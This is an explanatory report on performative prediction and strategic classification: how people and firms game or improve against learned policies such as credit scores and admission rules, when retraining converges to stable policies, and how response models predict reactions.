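# Predicting how agents will react to a learned policy, and steering the long-run result

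## What goes wrong when people react to the rule that judges them?

To predict which loan applicants will repay, a bank usually looks at which characteristics of past borrowers went with repayment and which with default, and turns the pattern into a credit score. Like most of machine learning, this method assumes that future applicants will come from the same population as past ones. Suppose that past borrowers with few open credit lines repaid more often. The bank starts using its score, people learn what it rewards, and a year later applicants have fewer open credit lines than past borrowers had. Some of them are no more likely to repay than they were before, so the number of credit lines now predicts repayment less well.

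The same thing can happen when a school's admission formula, a spam filter, a tax schedule or any other rule is learned from data and applied to people or firms who care about the result. Several fields have studied this problem using different terms, so this report uses the following ones. The learned rule is the *policy*, and whoever sets it is the *operator*. An *agent* is a person, firm or AI system that the policy affects and that can change its behaviour in response.

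Agents can respond to a policy by gaming it or by improving. *Gaming* is changing what the policy measures without changing what the operator cares about. For example, a loan applicant who closes three unused credit cards the week before applying changes a number the bank looks at but not her ability to repay. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might count books when it selects students. Parents could then fill an attic with books that nobody reads, without breaking any rule. Another loan applicant might respond to the bank's criteria by paying off her debts, which makes her less likely to default. This is *improvement*, and the bank has every reason to welcome it.

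A forecast can change the outcome it predicts even when nobody is trying to influence the policy. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a bank that judges an applicant risky and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Similarly, a student may stop studying after hearing that she will probably fail, an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). A forecast can also make itself wrong. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point to traffic services, where a report of a quiet route sends drivers onto it until it is busy.

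These reactions change the data in different ways. Gaming changes the characteristics that the bank records but not repayment, while improvement changes both. A punishing interest rate can change who repays without changing the recorded characteristics. If a bank knows only that its score has started to make more mistakes, it can't yet tell which of these has happened, and the remedies differ.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

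Economists described this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985, claimed in a joking footnote to a 1975 conference paper that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. Economists now call this *Goodhart's law*. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is broader and came later.

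*Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) describes the episode behind the footnote. Around 1970, Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable relation between how much money the British public held, its income and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control money growth if the relation was stable. It lifted the limits in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relation implied, and the equation failed within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart's explanation is that banks, once free to compete, offered such high deposit rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing what they borrowed. Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead.

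Goodhart had more evidence than one failed equation. He noticed that the relation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, held up through the same years, and that in most developed countries the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure. This comparison suggests that choosing a measure helps break its relation, but it comes from a single turbulent period and is too little evidence to say that such a relation "will collapse".

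Robert Lucas, an American economist, offered a reason why such regularities stop holding. Economists in his day used past data to estimate equations for how consumers, firms and workers behave, and combined them into large statistical models of the economy. To compare two policies, they ran the model under each one without changing the equations. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that the equations describe decisions people made while expecting the old policy. If the policy changes, so do their expectations, and then their decisions. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over a few quarters, but denied that this was any evidence about what a new policy would do.

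One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm recover part of the cost of new equipment through its taxes. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such measures as if every change were permanent. But a government that uses the credit against recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy equipment before it ends. Lucas calculated what firms would do if they knew the credit was typically absent for five years and then available for one. Switching it on raised the stock of equipment they wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-change method implied. Lucas used a simple model and expected that more realistic delays would lower the ratio somewhat, but the standard method could still miss most of the policy's intended effect.

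Lucas claimed little originality for the argument. He named Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman as forerunners, and later writers credit the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch with a version from 1938. Lucas was also less pessimistic than his reputation suggests. He thought economists had some hope of forecasting how people would respond to a fixed rule that they knew and understood, but none when the government improvised.

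### Data that depend on the policy

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can affect the outcome and still come true. If the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, then a curve of outcomes against forecasts must meet the diagonal at some point, where the outcome equals the published forecast.

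That result concerns one public number. A credit score is a separate forecast for every applicant, based on many characteristics, and Perdomo and colleagues extended the theory of machine learning to cover it. Write θ for the parameters of the policy, for example the weight that it gives to each characteristic. A record is a pair z = (x, y), where x is what the bank observes about an applicant and y is what happens afterwards, repayment or default. Standard theory takes all records from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, D(θ): the function that gives the data the operator will see after deploying policy θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the policy is on a given record. The *performative risk* is the average loss of a policy on the data that the policy itself brings about:

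PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters θ appear twice in the definition because a new policy gives people different scores and also changes the people it scores. The definition makes no assumption about the mechanism, so D(θ) can represent gaming, improvement or the effects of a ruinous interest rate. It does assume that a policy produces the same data whenever the operator deploys it, which rules out effects that build up over time.

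Analysts normally check a policy with a held-out test, in which they fit the policy to part of the records and measure how well it does on the rest. This catches a policy that has memorised its training data. It cannot estimate performative risk, because all the records come from the same past, when people were living under the old policy or under none. Collecting more of these records only describes that past more precisely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the performative risk of a new policy as the sum of its risk on today's data and the change in risk when people react. A held-out test estimates the risk on today's data but in general gives no information about the change.

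A toy model from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the test can even rank policies in the wrong order. They present it as a biased coin, but it also works as a lending problem. Applicants fall into two equally large groups, marked X = 1 and X = −1. The policy gives each applicant a predicted chance of repayment of ½ + θX. The real chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the distance of each group's chance from one half without any policy, and ε is the strength of the reaction. A good score brings cheap credit, which helps people repay, and a bad score does the opposite. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2, and the past records date from a time when everyone received a score of one half. In those records the groups repaid 70% and 30% of the time.

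A policy with θ = 0.2 predicts exactly those rates, and its average squared error on held-out records is 0.21. A policy with θ = 0.3 predicts 80% and 20%, and its error on the same records is higher, at 0.22. Once the bank deploys them, however, the policy with θ = 0.3 has the lower error, 0.184 compared with 0.194, because its more extreme scores push the repayment rates further apart, to 76% and 24%.

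### Who moves first

To calculate anything like this, the operator needs to know D(θ), but the definition doesn't provide a way to find it. One way is to model the operator and the agents as players in a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. Hardt and colleagues based the study of *strategic classification* on this game in a paper they circulated in 2015 and published in 2016. Earlier work on spam and intrusion had often modelled contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That fits admissions badly, since a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits her.

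Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting Contestant, who sees the rule and may then change his characteristics at a cost both players know. Jury may know the whole population and the right answer for every member or, more realistically, have only a sample of labelled examples. Jury wants its decision on the altered characteristics to match the right answer for the original ones. Contestant changes his characteristics only when the least costly change that would get him accepted costs less than acceptance is worth to him.

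Commitment means that Jury cannot revise the rule after Contestant has replied, and that Contestant knows this. In the book example, suppose that a place at the school is worth the price of 40 books and that the children who will do well are those from homes with more than 100. If the school admits every home with more than 100 books, families with a little over 60 will buy enough to get in. If it commits to a bar of 140, reaching it is worthwhile only for families who already have more than 100, and the school admits the right children. Some of their families must buy books they won't read, but Jury's payoff doesn't include that cost. The higher bar works only because parents believe the school will keep it. If they expected the school to admit at 100 after all, they would buy only up to 100.

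So the game satisfies Lucas's condition by construction, because the agents know the rule and expect it to last. Many real operators prefer to hide their rules. Lenders in particular worry that a public score invites gaming. Hardt and colleagues allow that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good decisions, but they warn that information leaks and that outsiders can often work out a rule by watching its decisions. When the rule is hidden, agents respond to their own estimate of it, which the operator cannot see, so the operator loses much of the ability to predict their response. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses an operator who assumes that the agents' estimate is close enough to the truth, and proves that small discrepancies can make the policy fail completely.

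The other demanding assumption is that agents find their best reply and that the operator knows their costs. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough guess at how much revenue a spammer would lose from each change to a message. The method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming, and even when the guess was well off. The reviews were real, but the costs came from the researchers' model, so the result is better evidence of the method's tolerance for error than of how spammers behave.

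Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Here, each record from D(θ) starts with an applicant (x, y) drawn from the population as it was before any policy. She changes her characteristics to whatever serves her best after costs, and the record pairs her new characteristics with her old y. The operator's best move in the Stackelberg game is then the *optimal policy*, the one with the lowest performative risk. It need not be a *stable policy*, one that retraining would leave unchanged. Keeping the old y assumes that every change is gaming. The wider framework drops this assumption and does not require the analyst to say what agents want. However, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out, its results rely on the assumption that the data shift smoothly as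 the policy changes, which may be hard to defend where people crowd just above a cut-off.

An operator therefore faces two separate questions. The first is whether anyone can predict people's reaction to a policy before it goes into use, since past records generally do not contain that reaction.

The other question is how to use the prediction. Choosing the policy with the lowest performative risk can make outcomes worse. In the lending example, the bolder policy got its smaller error partly by pushing the weaker group's repayment rate down from 30% to 24%, since outcomes closer to certainty are easier to forecast. Medical predictions often have the opposite aim. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) observes that a doctor may predict an illness in order to prevent it. If the doctor succeeds, the forecast turns out to be wrong. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) stresses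 that the loss function can reward good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts, so the mathematics can accommodate either aim. People still have to decide which outcomes are good, and for whom.

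## Does retraining on fresh data solve the problem?

Companies that rely on predictive models already handle changing data by *retraining*. They deploy a policy, collect new records while people live under it, fit a new policy to those records, deploy that one and repeat. The steps are the same whether a recession, a new competitor or the policy itself changed the data. Perdomo and colleagues asked whether this process, which engineers often regard as endless, can reach a stopping point. If the policy causes the change, retraining might produce a policy that already fits the data that result from deploying it.

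The school that counts books shows how this could happen. As before, suppose that a place is worth the price of 40 books and that the children who do well come from homes with more than 100. Suppose also that homes are spread evenly over the possible numbers of books, and that the school later learns how every child did. It starts with a bar of 100. The next year it finds a crowd of homes just above 100, most of which bought books to get there, so it moves the bar just beyond the crowd. The following year the crowd has moved up too. After about twenty rounds the bar reaches 120. Half the homes in the crowd had more than 100 books all along, so the school sees no reason in its records to raise the bar again. It still admits children from homes that started with 80 to 100 books. If it had committed to a bar of 140, it would have admitted none of them.

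### Stable and optimal policies

In this example 120 is a stable policy and 140 is the optimal one. The exact definitions differ in a single symbol:

- θ_S is *stable* if it minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_S).
- θ_O is *optimal* if it minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, with Z drawn from D(θ).

The operator can test whether θ_S is stable by checking whether any other policy fits the data θ_S produced better. Finding the optimal policy requires comparing how well each policy fits the data that it would produce if deployed.

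The biased coin model of Perdomo and colleagues, which underlies the earlier lending example, gives a numerical example of the difference. This time μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.25, so after a forecast of ½ + θx the event happens with probability ½ + 0.1x + 0.25θx. Before any deployment the forecast has no effect, so the best fit is θ = 0.1. Once the operator deploys some θ, the best fit to the new data is 0.1 + 0.25θ. Each round of retraining applies this formula to the current θ.

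| Policy | θ | Forecast for x = +1 | True chance after deployment | Squared error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.2350 |
| First refit | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.631 | 0.2328 |
| Second refit | 0.131 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.2324 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2300 |

The stable forecast is accurate: for x = +1 the policy predicts 0.633, and the event happens 63.3% of the time. The optimal policy predicts 0.70 when the true probability is 0.65, yet its error is lower. The squared error of a forecast has two parts. The first is the unpredictability of the event, p(1 − p), where p is the event's probability. This is largest when p is one half. The second is the square of the gap between the forecast and p. The optimal policy's exaggerated forecast raises p from 0.633 to 0.65, which reduces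 the first part from 0.2322 to 0.2275 and adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the second.

Retraining can't reach this policy and would move away from it if it started there. An operator who deploys θ = 0.2 and then refits gets 0.15, because the data show that 0.70 was too high. The correction raises the error from 0.2300 to 0.2313, and further refits lead back to 0.133.

### Why each refit gets closer

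In the coin example, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable policy to a quarter of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance shrinks similarly whenever people react weakly enough, and their condition depends on three quantities.

The *sensitivity* ε measures how strongly the data respond to the policy. If two policies differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between two sets of data is the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance that records must move to turn one set into the other. The other two quantities describe the loss function. *Strong convexity* m means that the slope of the loss increases at a rate of at least m as the policy moves, so the loss curves upwards everywhere. *Smoothness* s limits how much that slope can change when a record or the policy changes by one unit.

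If two policies are a distance d apart, the data sets they produce when deployed differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most sεd. Under strong convexity, the slope changes at a rate of at least m as the policy moves, so the best fits to the two data sets are at most sεd/m apart. Refitting therefore multiplies the distance between any two policies by at most εs/m. If ε is below m/s, this factor is below 1, and repeated refitting converges to the only stable policy from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to that policy is at most (εs/m)^k times the original distance.

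For the coin, m and s are both 2, so the factor is ε, or 0.25. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance a thousandfold. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 rounds, which matters a great deal to a lender who must wait a year or more in each round to see who defaults.

A related argument limits the distance d between the stable and the optimal policy. Let K be the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. On the data of the stable policy, switching to the optimal one raises the average loss by at least md²/2. The optimal policy can offset this increase only by shifting the data, which lowers the average loss by at most Kεd. So d can be no larger than 2Kε/m, and the two policies nearly coincide when people barely react. In the coin example, the bound holds but is close to useless, because it allows a distance of 0.5 when the actual distance is 0.067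 and θ only ranges from 0 to 1.

### What can happen when the reaction is stronger

Perdomo and colleagues showed that the condition cannot be loosened in general, because for any ε at or above m/s there are some problems on which retraining never settles. One of their examples can be recast as a traffic forecast. An app publishes a number θ between 0 and 1 as the probability that a road will be jammed. If θ is ½ or more, drivers stay away and the road is clear; otherwise they come and the road is jammed. The best fit is 0 after a clear day and 1 after a jam, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and every forecast is as wrong as possible. No stable policy exists, but a constant forecast of ½ is optimal and has a quarter of the error.

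Here the data jump when the forecast crosses ½, so no finite ε describes the reaction. Retraining can also fail when people react only slightly. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of its range to the other. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where retraining keeps switching between the two ends forever, however small ε is.

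Retraining can still work on a given problem when the limit is exceeded. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 records from a public credit data set. Simulated applicants changed three of their ten recorded characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, in proportion to the weight the policy gave each one, but whether they repaid did not change. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. The researchers also tried a slower method that takes one small step towards a better fit each round. It also settled for small ε, although none of the values they tested met the condition they had proved for that method, so the condition was stricter than this simulation required. The researchers chose how simulated applicants would react, so the results don't show how strongly real applicants react.

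### Relaxing the assumptions

The basic theorem assumes that the operator sees the whole population after every deployment. With a finite sample, the original proof requires a number of records per round that grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Later results require far fewer records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2020 result showing that the policy still converges, under the same limit on ε, when the operator adjusts it slightly after every record. Redeploying after each record works well when people react weakly, but when they react strongly it is better to collect more records between deployments, which means fewer deployments and more records in total.

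Neural networks violate strong convexity because their loss can have many separate minima as a function of their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory in terms of a network's forecasts. This version assumes that two networks that give everyone the same forecasts produce the same data, which is more realistic because applicants see their scores and not the weights. Common losses such as the squared error are strongly convex in the forecast, so a version of the convergence theorem holds again.

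Operators also have records from earlier rounds, which plain retraining doesn't use. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that fitting to the last two rounds together raises the guarantee's limit on the ratio from 1 to about 1.15. But with more than five rounds, the same proof covers fewer cases than it does with the latest round alone.

A larger change is to use a random mixture of policies instead of one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) considers an operator who retrains many times and then picks at random among the resulting policies. On average this mixture is close to stable, and the result holds with a finite number of records and no assumption about D(θ). It would apply to the traffic forecast, where no single policy is stable. But a lender that draws its policy at random may treat identical applicants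 differently, which could be hard to defend to them or to a regulator.

Randomness seems difficult to avoid in general. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable policy is PPAD-hard once εs/m is no longer safely below 1. Nobody knows an efficient general method for PPAD-hard problems, which include finding equilibria in games. The paper also notes that the number of deployments needed for a stable mixture grows as a power of the precision required, and it studies ways to use fewer.

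Several operators may also retrain on the same population, as competing banks do. Piliouras and Yu found that such operators converge under some conditions and behave chaotically under others, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers have extended the convergence theorem to policies whose effects build up over time.

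### How sure can the operator be about one applicant?

Even a stable policy leaves uncertainty about each person. A *prediction set* can express this uncertainty by listing the outcomes that remain plausible. For a loan, the list may be "repay", "default" or both. A method has 90% coverage if the list contains the true outcome for at least 90% of applicants. Listing both outcomes for every applicant gives perfect coverage but no information. Conformal prediction, a standard technique, uses past records to set the length of the lists, but its coverage guarantee can fail if the policy then changes the population.

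Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, studied what an operator can guarantee for the population that a stable policy brings about. Their answer depends on a sensitivity L, and they describe L of 1 or more as the case where agents can shift their characteristics at least as fast as the policy changes. In that case, no method can promise both coverage and an informative list in every environment with that sensitivity, however many records the operator collects.

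The proof compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, the event is always slightly more likely than the forecast, up to a ceiling near 1, and in the second it is always slightly less likely, down to a floor near 0. Retraining moves the forecast up to the ceiling in the first world and down to the floor in the second, so the correct lists at the two stable policies are opposites. But under any single deployment the two worlds look almost the same, and for any number of records, the difference between them can be made too small to detect.

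This is a worst-case result. An informative set exists in each of the two worlds, but the operator can't tell which world it is in. A lender who knew more about its applicants could do better. The result also assumes that a stable policy exists, and it concerns average coverage over the population, so coverage could be poor for a particular group.

Interpreting the threshold of 1 also requires knowing how changes in the data and the policy are measured. Mahrous and Di Pietro measure shifts in the data by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Unlike the earth mover's distance, it ignores how far a record moves, so many tiny changes can count as a large shift, and the speed at which agents change their characteristics does not by itself determine L. L also depends on the scale used to measure changes in the policy.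 The proof uses the forecast probability itself, and the threshold would be different on another scale.

Their lending model makes L more concrete. A bank lends to everyone above a cut-off, and receiving a loan changes an applicant's chance of repayment by λ. A small change in the cut-off affects only the applicants whose loan decisions flip, so L is at most λ times the density of applicants near the cut-off. The model assumes that nobody games the score. If people crowd just above the cut-off, the density there rises, and L can rise with it.

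When L is below 1, informative sets are possible but require roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is about 11 times as much at L = 0.7 and 100 times at L = 0.9. In the coin example, the stable policy is 0.1/(1 − ε), so any error in estimating the 0.1 is multiplied by 1/(1 − ε). At a sensitivity of 0.7, the error more than triples, and the operator needs estimates more than three times as precise to offset it. Because precision improves only with the square root of the number of records, this takes about 11 times as many records.

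The factor of 11 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, too rough for planning how much data to collect, because the theory leaves out constants and logarithmic terms. Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran simulations and fitted a line to the number of records required, which shows a sensitivity of 0.7 multiplying the requirement by about six. Their practical advice, which is more robust than the number, is that if L is too high, more data will not help and the operator should instead reduce the forecast's influence on decisions.

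### Is a stable policy worth reaching?

Retraining is attractive mainly because it needs no response model. The bank doesn't have to know what applicants want, how hard it is for them to change or whether they are gaming or improving. It can also check whether a policy is stable by collecting current records, fitting a new policy to them and seeing whether the new one does any better on those records. It can't check whether a policy is optimal this way, because current records generally don't show what data another policy would produce. For the same reason, stability is weak evidence that a policy is good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable policies to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

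The main drawback of retraining is that real people live under every intermediate policy. In the book example, about twenty year groups pass through the school before the bar settles. Kehrenberg and colleagues think that retraining to stability is only practical when records are easy to get, for instance from a simulation. Drivers may settle into a new pattern within hours, but borrowers can take years to learn what a score rewards, and the bank must then wait to see who defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for an operator who has to learn from real deployments when people react slowly. A simulation good enough to replace those deployments would be a response model, so the operator would lose the main advantage of retraining.

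They also know of no data set that records how a real population responded to a range of policies. The evidence that retraining converges when ε is small therefore comes from proofs and from simulations with invented reactions, which don't show how often ε is small in practice.

Even when the convergence condition holds, retraining can settle on the worst available policy. Suppose that x in the coin model initially gives the operator no information, so that the event happens with probability ½ + 0.6θx, and let θ lie between −½ and ½. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.6, so retraining converges to θ = 0, a forecast of one half for everyone. The squared error there is 0.25, higher than for any other θ. The two most extreme policies have the lowest error, 0.20. One of them forecasts that the event is certain for everyone with x = +1 and impossible for everyone else, which causes it to happen at rates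 of 80% and 20%.

If x distinguishes two groups of borrowers who are equally likely to repay, retraining treats them alike, while the policy with the lowest error makes one group succeed and the other fail. A bank that cares about its borrowers would prefer the stable policy here, even though it has the highest error. In the book example, the optimal policy is better for the school, but retraining stops before reaching it. The bank and the school can't tell from the retraining records which case they are in.

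## How can a reaction be predicted before a policy is deployed?

A *response model* describes what agents will do under each policy the operator might deploy. With such a model, a bank can use its existing records to predict how each applicant would react to a proposed score, then estimate the score's performative risk before deploying it.

Most researchers build the model from individual behaviour. Rosenfeld (2024), in *Strategic ML*, divides the task into what people want, what they know and what they do. In the standard model an agent wants a favourable decision, knows the policy exactly, and can change her characteristics at a cost. If her characteristics are x, she chooses the new characteristics x′ that maximise

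(value of the decision at x′) − (cost of changing x to x′).

Her choice is called her *best response*. To predict the data D(θ) that a policy will produce, the operator replaces x with x′ in every old record. According to Podimata's *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, researchers have mainly used two assumptions about what the agent values. Either she cares only about passing a threshold, or she values every increase in her score. These assumptions lead to very different predictions.

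### Replies to a cut-off

Suppose that a bank approves everyone who scores 600 or more, that approval is worth 1 to every applicant, and that each extra point costs an applicant 0.02. Going beyond 600 brings no further benefit, and stopping short of it brings none at all. An applicant below the cut-off therefore either stays where she is or moves to exactly 600. Moving is worthwhile if 0.02 × (600 − x) is at most 1, so everyone from 550 to 599 moves up to 600 and everyone else stays put. (An applicant at exactly 550 breaks even, and counts here as moving.) For a cut-off θ and an approval worth v, the general formula is:

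- x′ = θ if x is below θ and the cost of moving from x to θ is at most v;
- x′ = x otherwise.

If there were ten applicants at every score before the policy, the bank will now find 510 at 600 and none from 550 to 599.

The same reasoning works when the score is a weighted sum of several characteristics. If the effort a change takes is proportional to its straight-line distance, the easiest way to pass is to change each characteristic in proportion to its weight. Everyone close enough to the acceptance boundary moves onto it by the shortest route.

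Other costs can make the prediction easier or harder. Hardt and colleagues studied *separable* costs, where the cost of a move is the amount the new profile requires minus the amount the old one contributes, or zero if that is negative. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. An applicant can then get accepted if she can reach the accepted profile that requires the least, so the operator can predict who will pass any policy, however complicated, from the amount that one profile requires. No such shortcut exists for costs in general. Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best policy closely is then NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

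### Replies to a linear score

Some decisions have no cut-off. For example, a lender may raise a customer's credit limit a little for every improvement in her score. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) analyses such policies. Its main application is an app that scores how people use their phones. The decision is worth w·x to the agent, where x lists her behaviours and w lists the weight on each. Changing her behaviour by d costs her ½dᵀCd, where C is a table of costs.

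With a single behaviour, the agent maximises wd − ½cd². Each additional unit of change is worth w, but the next unit always costs more than the last, and after a change of d the marginal cost is cd. She stops when the two are equal, at d = w/c. With several behaviours the same condition is Cd = w, which gives

d = C⁻¹w.

People change a behaviour more if it has a larger weight and less if it is harder to change. The diagonal entries of C measure how hard each behaviour is to change by itself. The other entries measure whether changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change.

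Suppose the app counts texts and calls with a weight of 3 on each, and the diagonal entries of the cost matrix are 1 for texts and 4 for calls. If the two behaviours don't interact, everyone sends 3 more texts and makes 0.75 more calls. If sending texts makes calling easier, and the off-diagonal entry is −1, they send 5 more texts and make 2 more calls. With this interaction, the policy can change a behaviour even after the lender removes it from the score. If the lender drops calls, people still send 4 extra texts and make 1 extra call.

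In this model, the shift doesn't depend on where a person starts. If everyone has the same costs, everyone's score rises by the same amount, and the lender can subtract that amount without losing accuracy. Borrowers still bear a cost equal to half their gain in score.

Both versions of the model start from records of how people behaved before they had any reason to react, but a lender that already uses a score has only records of people reacting to it. If the score is linear and the lender knows C, it can recover the original behaviour by subtracting the shift that the formula predicts for the current score. A bank that uses a cut-off can't do this, because an applicant who climbed from 550 to 600 looks exactly like one who was always at 600.

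### When agents have different costs

Björkegren and colleagues let people differ in how easily they can game the policy. Someone with gaming ability a shifts by aC⁻¹w, so a person with an ability of 10 shifts ten times as far as one with an ability of 1. The score then reflects both the quality the lender cares about and gaming ability, so subtracting a common amount no longer corrects it.

Researchers simulated a population in which some people had an ability of 1 and others 10. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 before people reacted and 3,961 afterwards. A policy that used the correct response model had an error of 1.9. When the response model used double the estimated costs and ignored all interactions between behaviours, the error was 10.8. The researchers chose the simulation to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the size of the gap is not typical. But the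 results suggest that a rough response model can be much better than none.

Differences in gaming ability can also help the operator. If reliable borrowers can change their behaviour more easily than unreliable ones, the reaction separates the two groups further and improves the forecast.

With a cut-off, a difference in costs changes which applicants move but not the score they move to. If the cost per point is 0.04 instead of 0.02, only applicants who start at 575 or above will move up, but they still move to 600. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) represents such differences by giving each group its own cost function. If every individual has a separate cost function, the operator may have too little to learn from, and Rosenfeld reports that learning a good policy can then be impossible in the worst case. If the cost instead depends only on the change and not on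 who makes it, a linear policy is about as easy to learn as it would be without gaming.

### What agents can change and what they know

A cost function based on distance gives every change a finite cost, so it treats every change as possible. A borrower can close a credit card, but she can't make herself older or honestly erase a past default. A *manipulation graph* represents such limits by listing the possible profiles and linking two of them if an agent can change one into the other. The cost of a change that takes several steps is the sum of the costs of those steps. The operator then predicts that people will move only to an accepted profile they can reach, which may not be the nearest one. Two applicants with nearly identical records may therefore react differently if only one of them has a route to approval.

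The operator may not know the whole graph. Podimata describes results showing that knowing a family of graphs that includes the right one can be enough. The added difficulty of learning then grows only with the logarithm of the number of graphs in the family.

Agents may also know the policy only partly. One way to model this is to assume that they share the same beliefs about the policy and maximise their expected payoff. Suppose that applicants to the bank think the cut-off is equally likely to be 580 or 620. Moving to 580 then gives only a 50% chance of approval, which is worth 25 points of effort instead of 50. Applicants from 555 to 579 move to 580, those from 595 to 619 move to 620, and the rest stay put. If they had known that the cut-off was 580, everyone from 530 to 579 would have moved there.

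Uncertainty reduces gaming in this example. The *price of opacity* is the change in error from hiding a policy, and it is negative when secrecy helps the operator. Hiding a policy can also increase error greatly, because the operator can't see what applicants believe. Those beliefs may differ between groups, for example when people learn about the policy from their peers.

All these models treat each agent's decision separately. But if a school has a fixed number of places, whether an applicant needs to improve her score depends on what the applicants just behind her do. Rosenfeld calls learning in this setting exceedingly hard. People can also choose whether to apply at all. If job applicants must pay for a test after an algorithm has screened them, they will apply only when their chance of passing justifies the cost. A model that includes only changes in characteristics leaves out the people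 who decide not to apply.

### The case against exact best responses

The standard model predicts that agents will crowd exactly at a cut-off and leave an empty gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that real data often show neither. In a 2003 data set of American credit scores, which ran from 300 to 850, the distribution looked continuous even though lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans. Lenders also considered other information and used different cut-offs, so this is weak evidence about how borrowers react to a single known rule. The review site Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to use fake reviews to push their average just past a rounding point. Researchers found no significant jump there either.

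On school exams in New York, scores did crowd just above the cut-off, because teachers who graded the exams raised some students' scores to that level. The crowd disappeared after grading reforms in 2012 largely removed that opportunity, although students still had strong reasons to pass. Exact best response seems to describe the teachers well, because they knew the cut-off and could set the score directly. Students control their scores much less precisely.

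The crowd remains even if moving is harder for some agents than for others, since everyone who moves still goes to the cut-off. In another variation, agents choose a reply that is only approximately best. They may then go somewhat past the cut-off, which spreads out the crowd, but they never stop just short of it, because they would gain nothing by moving there, so the gap just below the cut-off remains. In a field experiment in Kenya, by contrast, Björkegren and colleagues found that people's replies varied widely even when they could see the policy's weights.

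The second objection is that retraining may never settle on a cut-off. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that no stable cut-off exists if some agents react exactly as the standard model assumes and a random fraction, however small, never reacts. Retraining then moves the cut-off up and down forever.

The earlier book example shows why. In it, retraining raised the bar from 100 books to 120 and stopped there. If 10% of families never buy books to reach the bar, it rises to about 119 instead. By then, the only homes with between 100 and 119 books belong to these families, and the children in them do well. The school therefore lowers the bar to 100, based on its records. The other families then go back to buying just enough books to reach 100, and the cycle starts again.

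Their third objection is that the standard model leads the operator to set harsh policies. They measure harshness by the *social burden*, the average amount that qualified people must spend to be accepted. They compare the standard model with all models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and lowering the cut-off never causes anyone to be rejected. Under mild further assumptions, the standard model gives the highest optimal cut-off, and therefore the highest social burden.

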